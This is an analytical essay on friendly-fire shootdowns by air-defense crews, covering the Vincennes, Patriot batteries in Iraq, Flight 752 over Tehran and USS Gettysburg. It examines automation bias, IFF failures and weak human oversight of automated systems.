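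The pilot, Mohsen Rezaian, might have heard the civil warnings if he was listening to the distress frequency. Fogarty thought he probably was not, since he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two air traffic controllers. Even if he was listening, he might not have realized the warnings were meant for him, because they described an unknown aircraft by its course, speed and position. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* reports that, by the Navy's later account, only one warning was clear enough not to be mistaken for a message to someone else. The Sides sent it about 40 seconds before the launch.

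The crew could not easily have reached the airliner's pilot except on the distress channel. Each American ship in the Gulf had only one radio for civil frequencies, which was tuned to that channel, and retuning it to air traffic control could take more than an hour. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June, a British Airways flight nearly collided with another airliner after an American warship told it to turn.

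The Vincennes crew nevertheless treated the unanswered warnings as strong evidence that Flight 655 was hostile, because each silence seemed to add to the case. But all the warnings probably went unanswered for the same reason, so the later silences added little evidence to the first.

The identification supervisor checked the timetable in the combat information center when the aircraft first appeared, but did not find the flight. Cox blames the dim light, confusion over time zones and the flight's late departure. The timetable listed a departure time of 9:50 in Iran, which was 9:20 on the ship, and Flight 655 left 27 minutes late, at 9:47 ship's time. A reader who converted the time correctly would have found no flight due at that moment, while one who forgot to convert it would have found a flight due in three minutes.

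Headquarters had first sent out airline schedules only five days earlier, so crews had little time to learn how often flights were late. The Vincennes's crew treated a delay of less than half an hour as evidence that the aircraft was not an airliner.

### What the crew of USS Sides saw

Commander David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, tracked the same aircraft and had also been told by the Vincennes that it was an F-14. He told the Naval Institute that he checked its altitude and speed, asked whether it was emitting radar signals, and had his ship point a missile-guidance radar at it. The aircraft flew on. Iranian military pilots usually turned for home when this radar was pointed at them, but airliners normally had no equipment to detect it.

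Carlson judged that the aircraft was not a threat because it was slow and climbing, it was sending out no radar signals, it was well within range of his missiles, and no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. Cox writes that Carlson took it for an airliner, but in Carlson's own account he still thought it was an F-14. He judged the threat correctly despite this misidentification because he considered what the aircraft was doing.

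Others on the Sides identified the aircraft as a commercial flight. One man read its civil code, saw it at 7,000 feet and took it for a regular flight that American crews called the "Haj". A shipmate said the two of them had reported this to the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. At 9:53 an observer noticed people in the room shouting about a commercial aircraft. Carlson says the identification reached him only after the Vincennes had fired its missiles.

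Carlson then heard the Vincennes announce that it would shoot. He was astonished and went through his reasons again, but he did not object. The Vincennes had the more advanced radar and an intelligence team on board, and he told himself that Rogers "must know something I don't know", but both ships had much the same data. He trusted the Vincennes crew because he trusted their equipment, although their conclusions no longer matched its data. Carlson later accepted part of the blame and said he should have pushed for a second look.

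Judging the aircraft was somewhat easier for the crew of the Sides than for the crew of the Vincennes. The aircraft was flying past the Sides but almost straight at the Vincennes, and Carlson was not in a gun battle. He could turn his attention to the Iranian patrol plane without having to decide whether to fire. Still, the experience of the Sides shows that an ordinary crew with less advanced equipment could judge the aircraft correctly within the same few minutes.

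### Was Rogers's decision reasonable?

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. Fogarty's superiors agreed. Crowe wrote that there was "no other prudent or responsible course" given what Rogers believed, and he held Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a battle.

This view of Rogers himself has considerable merit. He learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before he fired. People he trusted told him that it was an F-14, that it had ignored every warning, and that it was diving and speeding up. Iranian aircraft could fire Maverick missiles from up to 13 miles away, and his own defenses became less effective inside 10 miles. He had said he would shoot when the aircraft reached 20 miles, but he held fire past that point because he was troubled that it was sending out no radar signals.

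The same defense does not apply to the people who informed Rogers. Crist wrote that the adviser's performance "leaves room for question". The adviser had passed on the reports of descent as fact, although a glance at the panel in front of him would have shown the height increasing. Rogers had made him the main judge of the air picture for operations in the Gulf, and had also assigned him to report both the sea and air battles to headquarters. The officer who would normally have coordinated the ship's air defenses was inexperienced and had become little more than a console operator, which removed a second check on what Rogers heard. In the last two minutes this officer repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, while a colleague asked the system more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles.

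Crist thought that the last false report of descent "may have been pivotal", but Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist has the better case, because airliners that have just taken off rarely dive toward warships. The report, if true, would have nearly ruled out an airliner. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

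Crowe's defense also depends on placing the burden of proof on the aircraft. He wrote that Rogers was entitled to connect it with the gunboats "until proved otherwise", and that "the proof never came". But the pilot did not know that he had anything to prove, and the proof was already on the ship, in the height readings and the civil code.

### How the ship came to be there

Criticism of Rogers increased in 1992, when *Newsweek* and ABC's *Nightline* reported that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters. Crowe had told a press conference in 1988 that the ship was in international waters, but according to Cox, Crowe later admitted that this was wrong. Fogarty's full report had recorded that the ship entered Iranian waters, but the Navy left this out of the version it first released.

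According to the Naval Institute's account, published after these reports, Rogers created much of his own emergency. He had driven north at top speed for about half an hour, although his helicopter was three times as fast as the ship and could have escaped without his help. He asked for permission to fire at 9:39, entered Iranian waters at about 9:40 and received permission at 9:41. The gunboats did not turn toward him until 9:42. The 9:42 time came from the ship's tapes, and Crowe disclosed it to Congress in July 1992.

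Rogers said he had wanted to bring the helicopter under his ship's protection, and he continued to deny having been in Iranian waters. Crowe defended the ship's right to be there and called the charges of a cover-up "patently false". The rules allowed a ship to pursue attackers into Iranian waters only while they still posed an imminent threat. The Naval Institute relies heavily on Carlson, who already considered Rogers too aggressive after an encounter with an Iranian warship a month earlier. But the evidence about the ship's position does not depend on Carlson, because the International Civil Aviation Organization used data from American naval officers to place the Vincennes well inside Iranian waters.

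This helps explain why the crew had so little time and attention for the aircraft, and why a takeoff from Bandar Abbas looked like part of a battle, but not why they misread a climbing aircraft. Fogarty examined the last seven minutes almost second by second but accepted the decisions that had led up to them. Rogers kept his command and later received the Legion of Merit. When a congressman asked Crowe in 1992 whether he found any fault with Rogers's conduct, Crowe replied that he had found no "malperformance of a criminal nature". The Naval Institute points out that under military law a commander can be held to account for much less than a crime.

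## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the computers of the US Army's Patriot air-defense system misclassified two friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. American soldiers fired because of these errors, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had misread correct data. The Patriot missiles destroyed both aircraft, killing the two-man crew of a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

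### What the operating mode left to the crew

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers watch the screens. It reports to a battalion command center. The Army sent the batteries to Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they had no assigned role against aircraft. They could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

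John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two operating modes. An operator must authorize firing in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes are one step apart on a ten-level scale of automation that Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. In semi-automatic mode, at level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. In automatic mode, at level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto. That step reverses the default outcome, which is what happens if the person deciding does nothing before the decision window closes. If the operator hesitates, the battery holds its fire in semi-automatic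 mode but shoots in automatic mode.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, among aircraft, where mistaken identity is much more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. It reversed that instruction in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for people to control each step.

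### The British Tornado

A Royal Air Force Tornado was lost shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March as it descended toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The main public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry.

The Patriot computer recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs, such as the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad, to cover the many types in use worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began to descend, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The crew queried its IFF, got no answer and fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as deciding and launching, which fits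 semi-automatic mode, though it does not name the mode.

Several checks that might have stopped them were missing:

- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply. It had passed a test before takeoff, and the cockpit did not display certain power failures, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedures for an aircraft without IFF.
- The battery could query the encrypted military code, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. If the transponder had lost power, Mode 1 would probably not have helped either.
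- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery, and they could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

The inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users, gives less than ten seconds. A minute is the better estimate of the time available, though the crew may have used only a few seconds of it, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing.

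Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado because, according to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waited while a real anti-radiation missile approached could have lost its radar and perhaps been killed.

The American investigation gave a narrower explanation. US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown, but it listed seven other contributory factors. One was the classification criteria, which it thought should have matched the known Iraqi threat. That threat was small because anti-radiation missiles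 usually come from aircraft, and UPI (2003) reported that no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

On 24 March a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf locked its radar on an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. He had mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one, according to the Defense Science Board, but he had good reason to feel threatened by its radar.

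UPI repeated a *Washington Post* report that the battery's crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode. If so, nobody could have vetoed a launch. Benjamin Lambeth wrote in a history, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, that "more than a few" other pilots had to maneuver hard and call radar planes for help after a Patriot locked on to them.

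### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, a British commander said there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement", UPI reported. Commanders had by then changed the procedure. Hawley explains that batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before a missile could be launched. The batteries would again hold fire by default, but only until someone ordered the launchers to ready.

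On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back from a mission near Karbala. The most detailed account of what the soldiers saw is *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a television reporter who was embedded with the battalion before the shootdown and later relied on unnamed Army sources. Echo Battery's screens showed a ballistic missile that several batteries appeared to be tracking, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's position. The battalion command center had the same track. With seconds left, an officer there ordered Echo to bring up its launchers, and two missiles launched.

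Accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to ready the launchers, and either did not know or forgot that in automatic mode they would then fire at once. Central Command said in a summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), that the command center ordered the launch. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 study in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". Hawley's version is the most specific, and Riggs's sources described the same order. But Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders worked, so there may be no way to settle the question.

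The accounts also differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command concluded that the soldiers had mistaken White's F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley says that the missile track was false and matched no real object, and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference. The Patriot interceptor turned on its seeker as it approached, found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

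The soldiers took agreement among themselves as confirmation. According to Central Command, a battery reported a missile, the command center accepted the report, a second battery reported the same thing, and everyone became "increasingly confident". But both batteries used the same kind of radar and software in the same crowded sky, so their reports were not independent.

For a better check, the operators could open a console display of the track's details and see whether it was moving as fast as a missile or only as fast as an aircraft. According to Riggs, the battery fired before anyone had looked at that display.

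Moments later, White's flight leader, in the other F/A-18, also appeared as a ballistic missile on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south. Riggs's sources say that Alpha's officers had orders to launch but examined the flight data first and did not fire. They had more time because they were farther back. The next day Echo Battery's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with the command center. Its officers had authority to fire but did not, because they no longer trusted the system. They were probably right, since sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft, but soldiers who have learned to ignore the screen may also ignore a real attack.

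### How 18% and "substantial success" can both hold

Two assessments of Patriot's performance in the war used different denominators and reached very different conclusions. The Army Research Laboratory called its rate of friendly fire, 18% of engagements, unacceptable. The Defense Science Board judged its missile defense "a substantial success".

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Threatening Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged and stopped | 9 of 9 (8 confirmed, 1 probable) |
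| Engagements by US Patriot units that destroyed friendly aircraft | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Coalition flights that Patriot shot down | 2 of about 41,000 (about 1 in 20,000) |

The nine intercepts show that Patriot did not miss the attacks it was meant to stop. They can't be used to judge false alarms, because a battery that fired at everything in the sky would also have stopped all nine. They also somewhat overstate Patriot's ability to stop missiles, since these Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had.

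The 18% is the share of engagements that were mistakes, and it depends heavily on the ratio of friendly flights to Iraqi missiles engaged, which was more than 4,000 to one. At one fatal mistake per 20,000 flights, 41,000 flights produce about two, or nearly a fifth of all engagements. With a tenth as many flights and the same nine missiles, the same error rate would produce an expected share of about 2%. Because there were so few engagements, one fewer mistaken shootdown would have lowered the percentage to 10%.

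Neither figure includes false alarms that did not lead to a launch. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If that is right, crews or their commanders held fire on nearly all of them, with the two shootdowns as the exceptions.

### Hawley's account of failed supervision

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air-defense commander at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team studied the official inquiries, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. Hawley concluded that the operators had shown automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output, or lack of output, without the checking the evidence calls for.

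He mostly blamed the people who had designed the system and prepared the crews. Soldiers trained through "rote drills", practicing a routine until they could perform it smoothly, and the Army took this as proof that they were ready for combat. They got little practice in deciding whether the computer had identified a track correctly. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions, and its own board of inquiry thought Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

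Automation also made it harder for operators to keep track of what was happening in the air around them. An operator who watches a computer run an engagement, instead of controlling each step himself, gradually loses track and then has only a few seconds to work out the whole situation when he is needed. People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods, and Hawley doubts that any amount of training could make them reliable at it.

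After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, the organization also taught crews a culture of "trusting the system without question". Yet tests had repeatedly shown that the computer misclassified tracks. CBS News cites a 1996 Pentagon report of "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s, and the network confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. Hawley found that such results had not reached crew training or operating procedures. Shortly before the invasion, a battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks, but nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, according to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs.

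The evidence is stronger for training and culture as explanations than for boredom. Riggs found Echo Battery's battalion tense and busy before the invasion, with false missiles repeatedly appearing on its screens. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer. A soldier in another battery, which made the war's first intercept, said he had wondered whether the missile was real. These soldiers were alert and willing to doubt the system, but they lacked a practiced way to tell a false track from a true one, and Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks.

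Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so his account is more than hindsight. But his study could not compare well-trained and poorly trained crews in the same situation. The closest comparison is between Echo and Alpha batteries, where the known difference was how much time each had.

### Software, missing IFF and crowded airspace

Other explanations focus on the machine. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that the way the military buys software sets operators up to fail. Contractors write it to fixed requirements, and soldiers try it only near the end of development, when basic changes are no longer possible. One of his examples is from 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's clock lost accuracy when its computer ran for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and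 had written a correction, but they had not prioritized it because they did not expect crews to run the system that long without restarting it.

Hawley makes much the same criticism of military purchasing, so the disagreement is mainly about emphasis. Bad software explains why a missile symbol appeared, but not why nobody opened the display of the track's speed. The system was partly to blame for that too, because it left only seconds to do so.

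IFF failure explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. When jamming blocked IFF in a 1988 exercise described by UPI, Patriot batteries "fired on" half of the friendly fighters that strayed into their zones, compared with 6% when IFF worked. But Hawley says the battery that shot down White's F/A-18 fired at a track with no aircraft on it. If so, even a perfect reply from White's transponder might have made no difference, because the computer would have attached it to a separate track.

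The Defense Science Board estimated that, in the crowded airspace, about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare failures would lead to shootdowns. It recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Tornado had followed the published route and height, but the planners had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

Waiting before firing can also reduce friendly fire. UPI describes a simulation from the 1990s in which friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds and hostile ones for at least 90. Waiting 60 seconds cut friendly fire by 86% and let no additional enemies through. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not simply have followed this rule, because they had only about 60 seconds and thought they were facing a missile.

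Much of the solution therefore lay outside the control station. CNA (2018), a research center that works for the US Navy, argues that having a person decide whether to fire is not enough and that people should control the whole process leading up to a shot. In the Tornado's case, people who had hours or weeks to decide could have narrowed the criteria, changed the aircraft's route or held the battery back until its communications equipment arrived.

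After White's death, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Hawley says this left them almost useless against ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly to ask permission first. Iraq fired no more of them. The Army later changed its training to teach soldiers how to question a classification, but a test of upgraded software still produced frequent simulated friendly fire. The Army's manual, quoted by Brookings, now allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, though they still usually engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. This rule alone would not have protected either of the lost aircraft, because the computer had classified both as missiles.

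### Army Patriot and Navy Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems have manual and automatic ways to identify tracks and to fire.

The Army and the Navy used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and Navy training warned them that equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that organizational policy strongly influences automation bias, and that the Army relied more on automation than the Navy did. They acknowledge that neither policy prevents disasters, citing the Vincennes, whose crew trusted the machine too little.

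Their account of that case slightly overstates what Aegis did. They write that it identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft, but it only recorded a civil code and a climb, and the crew had to draw the conclusion. The Navy's skepticism about equipment also did not necessarily protect aircraft. The 1991 training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warns that IFF may malfunction, then tells crews that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so a Navy crew following that instruction could have shot down the Tornado too.

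The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of policy, because a two-person Patriot crew waiting in a truck for ballistic missiles differs from a cruiser's crew in many ways besides doctrine. Kahn and colleagues do not give error rates for the two systems, so they cannot show which policy causes fewer mistakes. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that policy affects whether people tend to accept a wrong output or override a correct one.

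Even that pattern may not be consistent. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that the ship had misidentified the aircraft as a missile, as Patriot units had done over Karbala.

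## Flight 752 over Tehran and USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

The Gettysburg's crew fired on two American jets after hours of Houthi cruise missile and drone attacks. Almost five years earlier, on 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defense crew expecting American cruise missiles shot down an airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. In both cases, others on the same side already knew what the aircraft were.

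### A departing airliner that seemed to come from Iraq

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 was a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv. Fifty-five of the people killed when it was shot down were Canadian citizens. Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board published its final report on the shootdown in March 2021. Three months later, the Government of Canada published *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), in which a team of officials tested Iran's account against public evidence and classified intelligence.

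An American drone had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani five days before the flight. Around 2 a.m. on 8 January, Iran fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American troops and expected the United States to strike back. The Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects Iran's political system, had placed mobile missile units around Tehran.

Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, later said that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire" and that the air-defense network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times that night and warned all units. The United States launched no counterstrike, so if Hajizadeh was right about the warnings, the crews had already received several false alarms from their own network.

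The unit that shot down Flight 752 was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles and can hit targets 12 to 16 kilometers away. Its display shows directions correctly only if the system is aligned with north, and the crew may have to realign it after moving the vehicle. According to Iran's final report, the alignment was off by 105 degrees. A preliminary Iranian report had put the error at 107 degrees, as Binnie (2020) noted.

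The wrong setting rotated everything on the screen. An aircraft to the southeast, at a compass bearing of 135 degrees, would have appeared at 240 degrees, a little west of southwest. Tehran's international airport was southeast of the unit and Iraq was to the west. Flight 752 took off toward the northwest, so it was approaching the unit, but on the screen it seemed to be coming from Iraq.

The misalignment should not have affected the aircraft's apparent speed or whether it seemed to be climbing. Missile experts told the Canadian team that a Tor in good condition should let its operator distinguish a large airliner from a cruise missile, but the team did not know how precisely this unit displayed height. The team also thought the operator might have concentrated on his assigned sector, which on his screen would have seemed to face Iraq, and neglected other signs that the aircraft was an airliner.

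Other checks may not have been available. The airliner's transponder was working and answering air traffic control, but Russian IFF equipment may use a different radio band from civil transponders, and Iran has not said whether the unit had IFF at all. The Tor can carry a camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. Some countries mark civilian air routes on their radar screens by hand, but such markings could have made matters worse here, because the misalignment would have made the airliner appear outside its route.

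### Forty-three seconds

The times below come mainly from Iran's reports. The Canadian team found no reason to doubt them, and security-camera footage confirms that the two missile launches were about 30 seconds apart. But the team could not confirm that the operator tried to call his superiors.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:52 to 05:55 | Air traffic controllers ask the military to clear Flight 752, and it does. |
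| 06:12 | The airliner takes off. |
| 06:13:56 | The operator begins analyzing the track and classifies it as a threat. |
| 06:14:19 | He reports it to a coordination center, according to Iran, but the message does not get through. |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile. |
| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes near the airliner, and its flight data recorder stops. |
| 06:15:09 | He fires a second missile. |
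| 06:18:23 | The airliner hits the ground. |

Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide. By Iran's own timeline, 43 seconds passed between the start of the operator's analysis and the first launch, 20 of them after the attempted call. Hajizadeh may have meant the time that seemed to be left once the call had failed. Either way, the operator had little time, since a cruise missile flying at 250 meters per second would cross the Tor's range in about a minute.

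Under the Guards' procedure, the operator needed the center's approval before firing, so a failed call should have kept him from firing on the airliner. According to Iran's report, he received no answer, concluded that the target was a threat and fired. The center had not received his question, so he could not infer anything about the aircraft from its silence.

The Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's statement that the operator fired without permission. It thought commanders had probably delegated authority to fire further down the chain of command than usual that night, but were very unlikely to have delegated it to a single operator.

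The operator had another chance to reconsider before the second launch. Many air-defense crews fire two missiles in quick succession and then check the result, but he fired one, saw that it had not destroyed the target and fired again. He used the interval to judge whether the first missile had worked, and nothing in Iran's account suggests that he also reconsidered what he was shooting at.

Hajizadeh blamed the failed call on an overloaded network or jamming. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming and considered an overload plausible, but pointed out that a general failure should have affected other Tor units too. Iran has not given outside investigators access to the unit's recorders.

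### What Iran's account left out

Iran's final report listed four failures: the misalignment, the broken communication, the misidentification and the launch without approval. The accident board treated the rest of the military's conduct as outside its investigation, so it did not explain how the Guards had trained or supervised the operator, what steps he took to identify the target, or what backup he had if the network failed.

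The Canadian team focused on the operator's commanders. Nine airliners had left the same airport that morning before Flight 752, eight of them after Iran's missile attack. If the unit was operating while misaligned, those aircraft would also have appeared to come from the wrong direction, and the operator should have asked the center about them. The team concluded that his commanders had very likely missed several chances to notice the error.

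In Iran's version, the crew had fewer chances to notice the misalignment. According to Iran, they caused it by moving the vehicle 100 meters at 4:54 a.m., then left the system on standby until 6:07. No airliner took off in the next five minutes, so Flight 752 would have been the first departure that the misaligned radar could show.

The Canadians doubted this for good reasons. A crew on the highest alert was unlikely to have left its system on standby for more than an hour, and a Tor that drives such a short distance under its own power does not normally need realignment. But their own version must also account for why the operator did not fire at the four airliners that left after the supposed move, if the unit was tracking them. Perhaps the center identified those flights for him and the network failed only with the fifth. The team inferred such exchanges from Iran's description of the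 procedure but cited no record of them.

Whichever version is true, the main safeguard failed. Iran had kept the airspace over Tehran open but required the military to approve each departure so that air-defense units would not mistake airliners for attackers. The military approved Flight 752's departure 17 minutes before takeoff. Iran has not explained whether anyone passed this approval to the missile units. If nobody did, the rule did not help those units recognize airliners.

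Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentification as "very high" for flights crossing the Iraqi border, "high" on four routes in western Iran and "low" for departures from Tehran. It assumed that air-defense crews would know which direction an aircraft was coming from. The misaligned screen made a low-risk departure from Tehran look like an aircraft coming from the direction of greatest danger. After the shootdown, the military repeated its assessment with the errors included and still concluded that Flight 752 had been safe to fly.

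At 3:40 a.m. Tehran time, the US aviation regulator banned American airlines from the area, citing the "potential for miscalculation or misidentification". Ukraine was not on the distribution list for that notice, and Iran issued no warning of its own before the flight.

Canada was seeking reparations from Iran, so it was not a neutral investigator, and outsiders cannot check the classified part of its evidence. The BBC's *Ukraine rejects Iran's final report on downing of flight PS752* says that Ukraine also rejected Iran's report, as a "cynical attempt" to hide the truth. But Canada's central criticism does not depend on classified evidence. One operator's mistakes cannot explain why a unit near a busy airport had no reliable way to learn which aircraft were airliners.

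Iran's conduct also weakened its credibility. Officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, and bulldozers cleared the crash site before foreign investigators could examine it. Even so, the Canadians found no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the shootdown. They had unconfirmed information that the operator might have been an instructor on the Tor. If so, inexperience would not explain his mistakes well.

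### The jets returning to the Truman

The Gettysburg directed air defense for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The group had been in the Red Sea for about a week when it first struck the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. Its ships and aircraft then spent several hours defending against cruise missiles and drones, according to Fabey in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, Air Force Times reports.

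The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with names and many of the conclusions blacked out. It describes how several sources of information failed at about the same time, as the jets defending the group were returning to the carrier. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists them:

- The cruiser's IFF malfunctioned.
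- The radar on an E-2D, an aircraft that watches the sky for the group, also malfunctioned.
- The cruiser had reduced the coverage of its main radar so that a helicopter could land.
- A new watch was taking over in the combat information center.

Link 16, the radio network that American ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. That evening it failed for about three hours and came back more than two hours before the shooting. The IFF faults had also recurred for weeks. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the IFF equipment sometimes showed old replies or failed to match a reply to the right track.

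The people on watch did not know that IFF was down. Suppose that working equipment gets a reply from 98 of every 100 friendly jets and never from a cruise missile. A missile is then 50 times as likely as a friendly jet to give no reply. If the equipment is down, neither replies, so silence does not help distinguish them. The Gettysburg's crew could therefore take silence as strong evidence of a missile when it was no evidence at all.

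Air Force Times reports that observers on the cruiser also believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s on their way to the carrier appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown". For these reasons, and because it expected more missiles, the crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

This resembles the scenario fulfillment that Fogarty suggested for the Vincennes, but the Vincennes's main system had correct data that contradicted the crew's belief. The Gettysburg's equipment had lost or mislabeled some of the data that could have revealed the crew's mistake. Even so, investigators found that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly, according to The Washington Times (2025).

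The cruiser fired two missiles within about a minute. The first jet's crew watched a missile rise and assumed its target was a drone they had been looking for. Then it turned toward them, and they ejected just before it struck. The second crew switched on their afterburners and waited with a hand on the ejection handle. The second missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them before hitting the water.

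### Who knew the jets were friendly

The aircrews knew the planes were friendly, and so did the people who had ordered them back to the carrier. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the minute the firing began, the strike group's military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly aircraft, on what the group had labeled a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that word of a possible mistake spread, but the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, did not give an order to stop for almost five minutes.

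Both launches were over by 11:26, so even a quick order would probably have come too late to stop the first missile, though it might have prevented the second. Investigators concluded that the admiral commanding the group should have intervened before the second launch, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

TWZ reports that people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. This is consistent with the five-minute delay if the calls came from people such as the aircrews, who could plead with the ship's crew but not give them orders.

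The lawyer's observation came very late, but the investigators found that people on watch across the group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown and had failed to provide forceful backup. This is the Navy's term for challenging a colleague's mistake and persisting until someone corrects it.

This happened partly because the ships had hardly worked together. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Before the deployment, a shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist. The cruiser took no part in planning the night's strikes, and people in its combat information center did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. Those who knew the plan might reasonably have assumed that the cruiser's crew knew it too, since the ship was in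 charge of air defense.

When commanders reassigned jets from the strikes to defending the ships, the captain was surprised enough to call his superiors with his concerns. Business Insider also reports that there was confusion over whether the Houthi attack had ended and that fatigue may have affected the crew.

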